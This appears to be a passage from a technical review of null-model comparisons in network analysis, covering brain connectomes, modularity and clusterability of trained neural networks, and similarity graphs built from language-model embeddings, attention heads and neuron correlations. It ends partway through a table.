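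Studies using other methods also found that distance explains a lot but not everything. Roberts, Perry and colleagues (2016), in *The contribution of geometry to the human connectome*, used a resampling method and concluded that the brain's layout in space makes a major but not definitive contribution to its topology. *Contributions of network structure, chemoarchitecture and diagnostic categories* calculates the energy needed to move a model brain from one pattern of activity to another. This took less energy on random graphs that preserved both degrees and approximate connection lengths than on those that preserved only degrees, and less on the real connectome than on either (p < 0.001).

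To test a claim about where connections lie, a researcher can instead keep the topology and shuffle the positions of the regions. Betzel and Bassett did this to test whether long connections serve as shortcuts. The strongest routes through the real networks used mostly short connections, and far fewer long ones than when positions were shuffled.

Distance may also account for part of the weight-placement effect that Bertamini and colleagues found. Strong connections tend to be short, but the study's rules for reassigning weights ignore length, so they break that relationship. *Structural determinants of dynamic fluctuations between segregation and integration* describes a method that avoids this by keeping the wiring fixed and swapping weights only between connections of similar length.

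*Null models in network neuroscience* (Váša and Mišić, 2022) describes a spectrum from liberal null models, which control few properties, to conservative ones, which control many. Comparing the same network with several of these models shows how much each added property explains.

### Cell classes in a fly larva

*A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome*, by Stavros Therianos, applies such a series to the brain of a fruit-fly larva. The network has 2,825 neurons and 109,438 directed connections, each weighted by its number of synapses. In the simulation, each neuron's activity is a single number that depends on its weighted inputs. The model does not learn and has no parameters fitted to data.

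Therianos compared the connectome with three null models. The first has random weights and the same numbers of neurons and edges. The second uses directed edge swaps, so it also keeps every neuron's in-degree, out-degree and out-strength, along with the full set of weights. The third keeps all of this and the number of edges between each pair of 18 cell classes. Therianos used 1,000 random graphs for each of the two stricter models.

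Degrees and weights were enough to explain the network's overall response. The largest amplification possible in a single step, divided by the long-run rate of growth, was 1.325 for the connectome, 1.309 on average for the degree-and-weight graphs, and 2.079 for the random weights. Therianos points out that part of this agreement is built in, because preserving out-strength limits how much the amplification can change. The number of independent activity patterns was also within a few percent of the second null model's when input reached the whole network.

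The spread of activity from a small set of input neurons was different.

| Graph | Share of neurons that became active |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 100% |
| Same degrees and weights | 66.8% |
| Same degrees, weights and cell-class connections | 39.2% |
| Connectome | 19.9% |

The share of neurons that become active is 80 percentage points lower in the connectome than with random weights. Degrees and weights account for 33 of these points, and cell classes for another 28. The remaining 19 come from structure finer than the 18 classes, and much of that difference lies in the mushroom body, the insect's centre for learning. In the cell-class graphs, 95% of the mushroom body's Kenyon cells, which store associations, became active, compared with 6.5% in the connectome.

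Properties coarser than the exact placement of synapses could still explain part of this remainder. None of the null models preserves in-strength. When Therianos restored it in a degree-and-weight graph, about 37% of the extra confinement returned, though not in the same neurons. The study tested in-strength and cell classes separately, so a null model that preserves both might leave a smaller remainder. The cell-class swaps could also connect neurons on opposite sides of the brain, since the 18 classes don't record which side a neuron is on.

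The study's other main finding has weaker support. The mushroom body has more influence in the connectome's dominant patterns of activity, its leading eigenvectors, than in those of any of the 1,000 degree-and-weight graphs. Its share for the top four patterns was 0.44, compared with an average of 0.21 in those graphs. But Therianos tested only the spread of activity against the cell-class null model. The mushroom body consists of particular cell classes, so the number of connections between classes could fully explain its larger share.

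### Permitted swaps in artificial networks

Artificial networks have stricter constraints than brains. Long nerve fibres take a lot of material and energy, but brains can grow them. Many of the edges that swapping would add to a graph of a language model are impossible. In a single pass through the model, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Attention heads in the same layer work in parallel, so they cannot influence one another. In models that generate text from left to right, a token cannot receive information from later tokens.

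Together these rules exclude most pairs of nodes. A graph with one node for each of 12 layers at each of 50 tokens has 359,400 ordered pairs of nodes. Only 84,150 of them, or 23%, lead to a later layer without going back to an earlier token. Random graphs that ignore these rules would place most of their edges between nodes that the model cannot connect.

The larval study's rule for cell classes also works for layers. Two edges can exchange targets only if their sources share a layer and their targets share a layer. In graphs that cover several tokens, neither new edge can run from a later token to an earlier one. The examples below use edges from layer 3 to layer 5.

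| | Edges before | Edges after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | token 2 → token 6, token 4 → token 8 | token 2 → token 8, token 4 → token 6 | Both edges run forwards |
| Forbidden | token 2 → token 4, token 6 → token 8 | token 2 → token 8, token 6 → token 4 | Token 6 would influence an earlier token |

A forbidden swap still counts as an attempt, as in ordinary rewiring.

Some swaps break the layer rule without creating an impossible edge. If one edge runs from layer 1 to layer 3 and another from layer 2 to layer 4, exchanging their targets gives edges from 1 to 4 and from 2 to 3. Both run forwards, but the number of edges between some pairs of layers has changed. Whether to permit this depends on the claim. These counts have to vary if the claim is that unusually many edges connect certain layers, but they should stay fixed if it concerns a pattern among individual components.

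Distance in the text can matter too. If most of a model's edges join nearby tokens, permitted swaps will still add too many long-range edges, as they do in brain networks. A limit on each node's total distance in tokens, modelled on the rule of Samu and colleagues, would prevent this.

Each added constraint leaves fewer possible swaps. The larval connectome has so many edges that swaps under the cell-class rule could still move about 84% of them. A small circuit may have only one edge between two layers, and that edge can never move under the layer rule. Checking how many edges have moved is therefore especially important for small circuits.

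No edge can move in a fully connected layer, because every neuron already connects to every neuron in the next layer and any swap would duplicate an existing edge. The wiring term in Bertamini and colleagues' identity is then zero, and any difference from the null model comes from weight placement. A researcher can still randomise the weights' signs by adapting the first step of Rubinov and Sporns' procedure. Suppose neuron A has a positive weight to X and a negative one to Y, while neuron B has a negative weight to X and a positive one to Y. Reversing all four signs leaves each neuron's counts of positive and negative weights unchanged. The second step then assigns the original weights to the new pattern of signs so that each neuron's positive and negative strengths stay close to their original values.

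## Testing whether a trained network's weights form modules

If a network's neurons formed modules with little connection between them, researchers could study one module at a time. To test for modules, a researcher turns the weights into a graph, searches for the division into groups that scores highest, and compares that score with the best scores found in random graphs.

### Scoring a division into groups

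*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) builds a weight graph whose nodes include the network's inputs and outputs. The edges are undirected and weighted by the absolute values of the network's weights. The graph omits any neuron that has lost all its connections.

The score is the *normalised cut*, or n-cut. Each group contributes a fraction, which is the weight of the edges that leave the group divided by the group's *volume*, the sum of its nodes' strengths. The n-cut is the sum of these fractions, so a low value means well-separated groups. In the six-node graph of two triangles joined by a bridge, each triangle has a volume of 7 and one edge leaving it, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 ≈ 0.29. Dividing by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's weight that leads outside, here 14%. For k random groups of equal volume, that share is about (k − 1)/k, so the n-cut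 is about k − 1.

Modularity is closely related to n-cut. If k groups have equal volume, modularity equals 1 − 1/k − (n-cut)/k, which again gives 0.36 for the two triangles. For groups of any size, *Unifying equivalences across unsupervised learning, network science, and imaging/network neuroscience* (2025) shows that dividing each group's contribution to modularity by its volume gives a score equivalent to n-cut. The expected weight that modularity subtracts then becomes a constant, so it doesn't affect which division scores best.

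Modularity's built-in baseline also fits layered networks badly, because it assigns some expected weight to connections between neurons in the same layer. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) trained small reinforcement-learning networks to be modular. The Louvain algorithm, a common method of searching for high modularity, gave groups that spanned too few layers, so they had to modify it.

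### Modules in random graphs

Six nodes can be divided into groups in 203 ways, and a search picks the grouping with the highest modularity. In the 54 graphs with the same degrees as the six-node example, the original grouping (A, B, C and D, E, F) has an average modularity of −0.10. Searching each of these graphs for its own best grouping raises the average to 0.18 and gives every graph a positive score, even though the edges are just as random.

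Larger graphs can be divided into modules in far more ways. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* shows that Erdős–Rényi graphs have high modularity because choosing among these divisions magnifies chance differences in where the edges fall. For example, *Comparing community structure identification* gives a maximum modularity of 0.208 for a random network of 128 nodes and 1,024 links.

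The modularity of a random graph also depends on its node degrees. In the simulations in *Partitioning and modularity of graphs with arbitrary degree distribution*, the best modularity was proportional to ⟨√k⟩/⟨k⟩, where k is a node's degree. Quadrupling every degree therefore halves the best modularity, and making the degrees less even while keeping the same average also lowers it.

Some algorithms are more likely than others to report groups that arise by chance. *Community detection algorithms* (2009) tested several on random graphs. Infomap, which does not maximise modularity, put all the nodes in a single group unless the average degree was low, while several other methods reported groups that did not exist. A researcher should therefore run the same algorithm, with the same settings and number of restarts, on every null graph. Only scoring the observed graph's groups on the null graphs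 would set the baseline too low, at −0.10 instead of 0.18 in the six-node example.

### The clusterability experiments

For the 2020 paper, researchers trained small image classifiers with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, then *pruned* them by removing 90% of the weights. They trained ten networks on each of three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles). They trained ten more on each dataset with *dropout*, which randomly turns off neurons during training. An algorithm that looks for a low n-cut divided each network's neurons into four groups.

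The main null model shuffled all the weights in each layer, including the zeros left by pruning. A stricter one shuffled only the non-zero weights, so the same pairs of neurons stayed connected. The researchers made 320 shuffles of each kind for every network and reran the clustering on each.

| Dataset | Dropout | Average n-cut, trained | Average n-cut, fully shuffled | Networks that beat every full shuffle | Networks that beat every non-zero shuffle |
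|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| MNIST | Yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Without dropout, all the Fashion-MNIST networks were more clusterable than their full shuffles, but only one of the ten CIFAR-10 networks was. Five of the other nine were less clusterable than all of their full shuffles. Even the clear differences were small. In these Fashion-MNIST networks, an average of 47% of a group's weight led outside the group, compared with 50% after shuffling. The paper calls the trained networks "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

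There may also have been fewer than 320 different shuffles. For every p-value in the paper's appendix, the number of shuffles that did at least as well as the trained network is a multiple of ten. That would be very unlikely with 320 independent shuffles, so the researchers may have counted 32 distinct ones ten times each. The lowest possible p-value would then be about 0.03 instead of 0.003. The main results used a separate set of shuffles, which may or may not have the same problem. Even with only 32 shuffles, all ten networks would be very unlikely to beat them by chance.

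The results also depend on the number of groups. They were similar with seven and ten groups, but with two, no MNIST or Fashion-MNIST network had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles. The architecture probably explains this. If all the weights were equally large, cutting the network between its first and second hidden layers would give an n-cut of 0.34. The MNIST networks and their shuffles both scored 0.33, so the algorithm probably just separated early layers from late ones, a division that shuffling within layers can't change.

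In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) replaced the 2020 analysis with a broader one. They used 12 groups, 50 shuffles per network and usually five networks for each kind of training. They also distinguished *absolute clusterability*, a low n-cut, from *relative clusterability*, an n-cut lower than that of the shuffled networks. The table shows pruned networks, some trained with L1 regularisation, a penalty on the size of the weights. In the convolutional networks, which process images with small sliding filters, the nodes are channels instead of neurons.

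| Network | N-cut before training | N-cut after training and pruning | N-cut shuffled | Networks that beat every shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain layered, MNIST | 10.2–10.4 | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Plain layered, MNIST, L1 | 10.2–10.4 | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 10.90–10.95 | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| Larger convolutional, CIFAR-10, dropout | 8.45–8.63 | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |
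| Larger convolutional, CIFAR-10, L1 | 8.45–8.63 | 4.70 | 0.74 | 0 of 5 |

In the last row, training with L1 regularisation and pruning nearly halved the n-cut, so these networks are highly clusterable in absolute terms. But networks with the same weights shuffled into random positions are far more clusterable than the trained ones, so the low n-cut is no evidence that training arranged the weights into modules.

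Filan and colleagues also tested six published networks trained on ImageNet photographs, comparing each with 100 shuffles. Five had a lower n-cut than every shuffle, and the sixth had a lower n-cut than 99 of them. Some differences were tiny. ResNet-50 had an n-cut of 4.125, compared with 4.185 for its shuffles, which means that 34.4% of a group's weight led outside the group, rather than 34.9%. This result is highly significant only because the shuffles' n-cuts barely varied.

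### Differences in strength between neurons

Shuffling a layer keeps its set of weights but evens out the neurons' strengths. Trained networks often contain a few dominant neurons and many that are nearly dead, and this unevenness can change the n-cut by itself.

Suppose a network has one hidden layer. Half of its hidden neurons, the "receivers", have strong incoming weights and weak outgoing ones. The other half, the "senders", have weak incoming weights and strong outgoing ones. The receivers get 9 of the 10 units of weight from the inputs and supply 1 of the 10 units going to the outputs. No neuron connects more strongly to particular partners than these strengths require. Grouping the inputs with the receivers and the outputs with the senders gives two groups with a volume of 20 each and 2 units of weight between them, so the n-cut is 0.2. Shuffling the weights evens out the strengths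 and raises the n-cut of this division to about 1. Compared with the shuffled networks, the original would seem strongly modular, although it has only two kinds of neuron.

The difference between the two kinds may not affect what the network computes. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Dividing a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 3 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 3 leaves the network's output unchanged. Rescaling the receivers this way and the senders the opposite way raises the n-cut from 0.2 to 1. Filan and colleagues rescale neurons similarly when they train networks to be clusterable, but their main results for plain layered networks use the weights as trained.

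Uneven strengths can also hide modules. Pruning leaves some neurons with no connections, and the graph omits them. Shuffling reconnects these neurons, so the shuffled graph spreads the same number of edges over more nodes. Sparser random graphs tend to score better, which makes the trained network look worse by comparison. The L1 results suggest a more extreme case, in which shuffling scatters a few large weights, which then link neurons into small, nearly separate groups. Filan and colleagues sometimes found such groups in trained networks and retrained those networks, because the near-zero n-cut did not reflect the network as a whole. The very low scores of the shuffled networks suggest that similar groups remained in the baseline.

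The 2020 paper's stricter shuffle, which rearranges only the non-zero weights, addresses only part of this problem. It preserves the number of connections each neuron has, but not their total weight. It also preserves any modules in the wiring, so a network that is no more clusterable than its shuffled versions may still be modular. In the Fashion-MNIST networks with dropout, the average n-cut was 2.01 after a full shuffle, 1.79 after a non-zero shuffle and 1.73 in the trained networks. About three-quarters of the apparent clusterability therefore comes from which connections survived pruning. Either modular wiring or uneven numbers of connections could explain that part.

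A better null model would rewire the surviving connections between each pair of layers while preserving every neuron's degree, then place the weights with a strength-preserving method such as annealing. It should preserve incoming and outgoing strength separately, because preserving only their sum would not distinguish the receivers from the senders, which have the same total strength. Neither clusterability paper used this null model, so we can't tell from their results how much clusterability would remain.

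Filan and colleagues also trained ten networks to memorise random labels for 3,000 images, and all ten were more clusterable than their shuffled versions. They trained another ten on 60,000 such images, too many to learn, and none was more clusterable than its shuffled versions. Clusterability therefore accompanies learning. Both findings seem to support real modules, but differences in neuron strength could also explain them, because learning makes some neurons stronger than others.

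The second finding, from the 2020 paper, comes from disabling parts of a Fashion-MNIST network. The researchers divided the network's neurons into ten groups and disabled each group one layer at a time, which gave 24 parts to test. They counted a part as important if it made up at least 5% of its layer and disabling it lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point and by more than disabling any of 100 random sets of the same size. Nine parts qualified. Disabling one of the parts, which held a quarter of the first hidden layer's neurons, lowered accuracy by 18.7 points, compared with an average of 0.4 for random sets. However, the random sets matched the parts only in number of neurons, and disabling a group of strong neurons would probably lower accuracy more whether or not the group was a module.

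### Modules in a different basis

All these tests look for groups of individual neurons, but a network may instead separate two functions into different combinations of neurons. Suppose one neuron's activity is a + b and another's is a − b, where one task uses a and another uses b. Disabling either neuron harms both tasks, but the neurons' sum depends only on a and their difference only on b. The functions are separate in a different *basis*, a different set of axes for describing the same activity.

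Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, search for such combinations. They transform a layer's activity and divide the result into three blocks, one for each of two chosen functions and one for everything else. They compare three kinds of transformation:

- a *permutation*, which only reorders the neurons;
- an *orthogonal* transformation, which rotates the axes but preserves all lengths and angles;
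- an *invertible* transformation, which can also stretch and skew the axes, as long as it can be undone.

In recurrent networks, the test disables one block, converts the activity back and measures accuracy on both tasks. The index is the smaller of the two intended accuracy losses minus the larger of the two side effects, with negative results set to zero. For example, disabling one block in a set of networks cut accuracy by 36 points at judging motion and 4 at judging colour. Disabling the other cut colour accuracy by 31 points and motion accuracy by 3. The index is therefore about 0.31 − 0.04 = 0.27.

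For image and language models, Saha and colleagues instead find an item's nearest neighbours in each block. The style ratio in the table is the share of neighbours in the style block that have the item's artistic style, divided by the same share in the content block. The content ratio is the reverse.

| Test | No separation | Permutation | Orthogonal | Invertible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, two unrelated tasks (index) | 0 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
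| Swin-Base image model, style (ratio) | 1 | 1.1 | 7.2 | 16.1 |
| Swin-Base image model, content (ratio) | 1 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 5.3 |

Sentence structure and meaning showed a similar pattern in three language models. The image and language results are weaker evidence about function than the recurrent-network results, because finding similar items does not show that the model uses the blocks separately.

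The increase from left to right can occur without modules, because each search includes all the options of the one before. Every permutation is an orthogonal transformation, and every orthogonal transformation is invertible. With enough freedom, a search can find modules even in pure noise. For example, the singular value decomposition rotates the inputs and outputs of any weight matrix so that each input connects to at most one output, which makes the matrix perfectly modular in that basis. A researcher who chooses the basis must therefore repeat the whole search on random data, just as one who searches for groups must repeat that search on random graphs.

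Saha and colleagues did this by shuffling the correct answers and fitting the transformation again. In ten recurrent networks that judged motion or colour, the average index was 0.261 with the real answers and 0.010 with shuffled ones. With random transformations that stretched the activity by the same amounts as the fitted ones, the index was 0.0009. Shuffling the answers is the stronger control because it repeats the fitting, which the random transformations skip. Shuffling the labels in the image model also brought its scores close to chance. When two tasks shared most of their computation, even the best of many settings gave an index of at most 0.052.

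These controls make it unlikely that the separation is an artifact of the search. They don't show that training created the separation, since none of them uses an untrained network. Content and style already differ in the images, so a network with random weights might keep them partly apart. The claim is also narrower than the paper's title suggests, because two functions chosen in advance can occupy separate combinations of neurons even if the network as a whole doesn't divide into modules.

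### Comparing groups of neurons in transformers

Some studies of transformer language models select neurons by their role and test whether those neurons form modules. In *No Clustering, No Routing*, Liu (2025) studied the neurons with the most influence on predictions of rare words in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-410M. Liu built a graph from the correlations among these neurons, ran the Louvain algorithm 100 times and kept the highest modularity, then compared it with results for 100 random groups of the same number of neurons. In GPT-2 XL, rare-word neurons with excitatory effects scored 0.11 and those with inhibitory effects scored 0.07, compared with 0.09 for the random groups. None of the differences in either model was significant, and Liu concluded that the rare-word neurons are spread out instead of forming modules.

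The comparison with random groups is sound, but each graph contains only the selected neurons, so its modularity measures whether they split into smaller groups, not whether they form a module within the layer. If they were all equally and strongly correlated, they would form one tight module, but the best modularity would be zero. To test for such a module, Liu could compare their average correlation with that of random groups, which should match the selected neurons in number and overall activity.

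Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, selected neurons that were unusually active on one kind of input, such as a class of images or a type of text. They measured how much these selections overlapped in an image model and in the language model Mistral 7B. Related subjects often shared neurons. Some of this pattern also appeared in a randomly initialised version of each model, and they suggest that training refines a structure already present. A simpler explanation is that similar inputs activate similar neurons in any network, trained or not. The study used only one random initialisation per model, so it is uncertain how much of the pattern appears without training.

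Disabling the selected neurons in Mistral showed that the groups were not cleanly separate. Pochinkov and colleagues removed enough neurons to lower accuracy on the target text by about 20%. Removing the neurons selected for philosophy papers cut accuracy on European Parliament proceedings to 44% of its original level, while removing those selected for the proceedings cut it only to 78%.

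## Similarity graphs of language-model activations and embeddings

Researchers have built similarity graphs from language models' tokens, neurons and attention heads, and have reported hubs, small-world structure and links between graph structure and model performance. Connecting similar vectors tends to produce hubs and triangles whatever the vectors represent. These findings therefore need a comparison with graphs built from random vectors or random activity, which few studies have made.

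### Hubs and fragments among token embeddings

A language model stores one vector, called an *embedding*, for every token in its vocabulary. In *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, Hu (2026) built graphs from the embeddings of six open models with vocabularies of 128,000 to 201,000 tokens. Two tokens share an edge if their cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between their embeddings) exceeds a threshold. Hu chose a threshold for each model that gave an average degree between 1.4 and 2.6.

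The degrees are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that most tokens have few or no edges while a few have very many. Hu also drew random vectors from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as each model's embeddings, and thresholded them to the same average degree. The degrees in the resulting graphs had a comparable tail, so the tail is not evidence of anything beyond the mean and covariance. Networks of words that occur together have a similar degree distribution, but this resemblance is therefore not enough to show that the models learned the structure of language.

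In every model, the 100 tokens with the most edges are mostly punctuation marks fused with line breaks, and at least 99 of them contain no letter or digit. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) likewise describes the top hubs among vocabulary items as mostly "junk" tokens.

The trained embeddings did differ from the random ones in another way. They form many small clusters, whereas the random ones tend to join into one large piece. The table gives the share of tokens in the largest connected piece, as a range across the six models.

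| Tokens in the graph | Trained embeddings | Gaussian null |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 2–13% | 17–55% |
| Only tokens that contain a letter | 1.9–8.7% | 11–35% |
| Spelling variants merged | 2.9–11.9% | 22–63% |

The last row concerns whether near-identical tokens explain the fragmentation. Between 26% and 42% of the edges join tokens that differ only in capitalisation or surrounding spaces, such as "Red" and "red". Merging these variants still left the models' graphs far more fragmented than their null versions.

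The Gaussian null rules out the mean and covariance as the cause of the fragmentation. Coarse categories could still explain it, since tokens may group by alphabet, by frequency or as forms of one word. Hu does not settle what the remaining clusters encode. A stricter null model would draw each token's vector from a distribution fitted to tokens in the same alphabet and frequency band, much as the larval connectome study preserved connections between cell classes.

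Hu also tested whether generated text follows the graph's edges from one token to the next. The order of the tokens does not follow the edges. In text from Qwen3-8B, 9.1% of consecutive pairs of different tokens were neighbours in the graph (95% confidence interval 7.7% to 10.8%), and shuffling the order of the generated tokens gave 8.4%, which is within that interval. In the other five models, consecutive tokens were neighbours less often than in shuffled order. The Qwen3-8B rate is still about 5,000 times the graph's density, because the tokens of one text come from a densely linked part of the graph. Comparing the rate with density alone would therefore wrongly suggest that generation follows the edges.

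An intervention on Qwen3-8B supports this. Hu rotated every embedding by about 8 degrees, either in a random direction or away from the token's neighbours. The random rotation removed 9% of the edges, and the targeted rotation removed 92%. On two prompts, the model's outputs after the two rotations did not differ in repetition or the other statistics Hu measured. The model could apparently write fluently without most of these edges, though two prompts are a small sample.

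### Small worlds without a matched null

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported small-world graphs in the token embeddings of Llama 2 in *From the New World of Word Embeddings*. They linked the most similar 0.2% of token pairs, just enough to connect all 32,000 tokens. The pooled clustering coefficient was 0.325 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.215 for the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.0032 for random networks with the same number of edges. No two tokens were more than six steps apart.

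This baseline rules out density as the explanation for the clustering. Uneven degrees probably explain little of it either. The formula for the clustering that degrees produce gives only about 0.009 and 0.007 when applied to the published means and standard deviations of the degrees, although it is rough for graphs with hubs. Similarity itself could account for much more. Hu's Gaussian null would test this, but Hu used it for degrees and connectedness, not for clustering.

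Liu and colleagues also interpret the larger model's weaker small-world effect as a sign of richer meaning. The two models' embeddings have 4,096 and 8,192 dimensions, and random vectors form fewer triangles in more dimensions, for the same reason that random signals form fewer triangles in longer recordings. Comparing the models therefore requires a separate null for each.

In *Do Large Language Models Play Six Degrees of Separation?*, Sayeedi (2026) made a similar claim about a model's activity while it processes text. The nodes are the tokens of one passage, and edges join tokens whose hidden states (the model's internal vectors at a given layer) have a cosine similarity above a threshold. From each passage, Sayeedi picked two words with very different meanings and looked for a path between them. The graphs counted as small worlds if such paths usually existed and had at most six steps.

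| Threshold | Qwen2.5-1.5B: pairs connected | Average steps | Phi-3-Mini: pairs connected | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0% | – | 12.3% | 4.9 |
| 0.81 | 7.5% | 4.9 | 42.0% | 3.6 |
| 0.75 | 48.5% | 4.3 | 64.2% | 2.2 |

Short paths alone are weak evidence of a small world, because the passages have only 150 to 300 tokens and random graphs of that size also have short paths. For example, a random graph with 200 nodes and an average degree of 5 has an average path length of about 3.3, using the approximation ln N/ln K. The averages also leave out unconnected pairs, which were the majority in Qwen at every threshold. The criterion does not include clustering, which the usual definition of a small world also requires.

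Sayeedi used an early layer of each model as the control, and almost no pairs in that layer were connected at the same thresholds. But hidden states often point in more similar directions in deeper layers, and with a fixed similarity threshold, higher average similarity produces more edges, as it does in brain scans. Comparing the layers at equal density, and each layer against a Gaussian null matched to its mean and covariance, would separate a change in organisation from a general rise in similarity.

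### Attention heads and reasoning

Huang and colleagues make the stronger claim that the shape of the graph is connected to how well a model reasons. For each attention head, they recorded the *query*, the vector used to look for relevant tokens, and averaged it over the model's answer to each of 400 questions, 200 at each of two levels of difficulty. They compared pairs of heads using *canonical correlation analysis*, which finds the combinations of one head's dimensions that correlate best with combinations of the other's. They transformed these correlations to give strong ones extra weight, then summed them to get the similarity score.

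At both levels, ranking the six models from lowest to highest loss on the correct answers also ranks them exactly from highest to lowest small-world index, which would happen by chance once in 720 times. Larger models mostly score higher, but graph size can't be the whole reason. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B both have 36 layers of 32 heads, yet on the easier questions their indices are 1.22 and 1.59. The index also rose during the training of Pythia-6.9B, from 0.46 to 1.19 on the harder questions, while the loss fell.

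Some details weaken this evidence. Anything that changes steadily during training will correlate with performance across seven checkpoints. The printed standard deviations over three seeds reach 0.88 for the checkpoints, which is more than the index's total rise. These deviations may be in different units from the means, since some of the deviations for the loss also exceed their means. Huang and colleagues chose the density of 25% after trying several, because it gave consistent comparisons across model families.

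The baseline of rewired graphs does not account for the triangles that similarity creates. Similarity alone should push the index above 1, but all the Pythia checkpoints except the last score below 1, so something else must also be affecting these graphs.

One possible explanation is the small number of questions. If two unrelated heads each have 100 dimensions of activity over 400 questions, their strongest canonical correlation will be about 0.87 by chance. If a graph uses only the 200 questions at one level and each head has 110 dimensions, at least 21 of the correlations must equal 1, even if the heads are unrelated. Heads with more dimensions therefore get higher similarity scores. If the scores depended only on the number of dimensions, the node degrees would determine the whole graph, so no edges could be swapped without changing the degrees, and the index would be exactly 1. Chance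 correlations could therefore move the index towards 1 by different amounts in different models.

Another candidate is the order of the layers. Every head computes its query from the activity entering its layer, and this activity changes gradually from one layer to the next. Suppose a model has 40 layers and each head is similar to all the heads within five layers of its own. The resulting graph has a density of 26%, about three times the clustering of its rewired versions and 78% of their efficiency. Its small-world index is about 2.3, higher than that of any model in the study, although its only organisation is the order of the layers.

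Three comparisons would test these possibilities:

- Shuffling the questions separately for each head, then rebuilding the graph, would show what index the small sample produces by itself.
- Giving each head random query weights, but the real activity of its layer, would keep the resemblance between nearby layers and remove whatever the heads had learned.
- Measuring Pythia before any training would show where the index starts. The earliest checkpoint in the study had already read 8 billion tokens, but Pythia's developers have published the untrained model too.

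Until someone runs them, the association between the index and reasoning stands, but its cause is unknown.

### What the pruning results add

Huang and colleagues also used the graphs to decide which weights to remove from a model. They divided the heads into communities with the Louvain algorithm and gave each head two scores. The *core score* is the share of a head's edge weight that stays inside its own community, and the *bridge score* measures how evenly its edge weight is spread across communities. A head's importance is how strongly the loss responds to a small change in its output. In Llama-3.2-3B, 89% of the most important quarter of heads had a below-median bridge score, compared with 37% of the rest.

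Their method removes fewer weights from heads with high core and low bridge scores, and from layers that contain many such heads. When SparseGPT, a standard pruning method, removed 70% of Qwen3-8B's weights, *perplexity* (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 30.1 with the same share removed from every layer, 25.1 with the best competing way of dividing the cuts, and 20.1 with the graph-based scores. The graph-based scores also gave the lowest perplexity in every other tested combination of model, pruning method and sparsity. These results are evidence that the scores are useful, and they do not depend on any null model.

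It is weaker evidence that small-world structure makes them useful. The table shows the index before and after SparseGPT removed half the weights.

| Model | Unpruned, easier questions | Pruned evenly | Pruned by graph scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1.82 | 0.80 | 1.14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.59 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.38 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.22 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
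| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The graph-based method keeps the index higher, but five of the six models still score below 1. Across all the methods compared, 34 of 36 pruned models score below 1, so by the usual cut-off they are not small worlds. The index also no longer ranks the models correctly. When both are pruned evenly, Qwen3-14B has a lower index than Llama-3.2-3B but answers 57% of questions correctly on a set of standard tests, compared with 46% for Llama.

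The improvement came from using the scores to divide the cuts among both layers and heads. When Huang and colleagues used the scores only to divide the cuts among heads, Qwen3-8B's perplexity at 70% sparsity was 40.1, worse than with uniform pruning. Using them only to divide the cuts among layers gave a perplexity of 30.3, about the same as with uniform pruning.

A head's degree may also matter more than its place in a community. The formulas give a head with no edges a core score of 0 and a bridge score of 1, so the method prunes it hardest. One could test this by calculating the scores on rewired graphs, where every head keeps its degree but the communities are random. If pruning worked equally well with those scores, the method would not need the original communities.

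### Predicting perplexity from neuron correlations

Zheng and colleagues claim that the correlations among a layer's neurons indicate how well the model predicts a text. For each model, they computed a correlation matrix for each of about 10,000 texts. They then trained *probes* (small predictive models) to estimate a text's perplexity from its matrix, and tested the probes on held-out texts. They do not claim that their graphs are small worlds, and they say that properties such as modularity remain to be studied.

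| Model | R² from activity | R² from correlations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.42 | 0.91 |

R² is the share of the variation in perplexity that the probe explains. The table shows the better of two probes in each case. With only the strongest 1% of correlations, R² stayed above 0.6. The test texts were new, so overfitting cannot explain these results, and the correlations contain a lot of information about perplexity.

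That information may not lie in the topology. The probe receives the entire matrix, and the position of each entry identifies the two neurons it refers to. For GPT-2 that is 589,824 numbers, compared with 768 for a probe that receives one activity value per neuron. Simpler features of the same matrix might do nearly as well.

A probe could estimate a text's length from the spread of its correlations, because correlations between unrelated signals vary more in short samples. The texts had between 256 and 1,024 tokens, and the standard deviation of such correlations is about 0.06 for 256 independent points and 0.03 for 1,024. Length may in turn help to predict perplexity, because tokens early in a text have less context.

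The same probes could be trained on simpler inputs to find out how much each feature contributes. The sizes below are for GPT-2.

| Input to the probe | Numbers per text | What a high R² would suggest |
|---|---|---|
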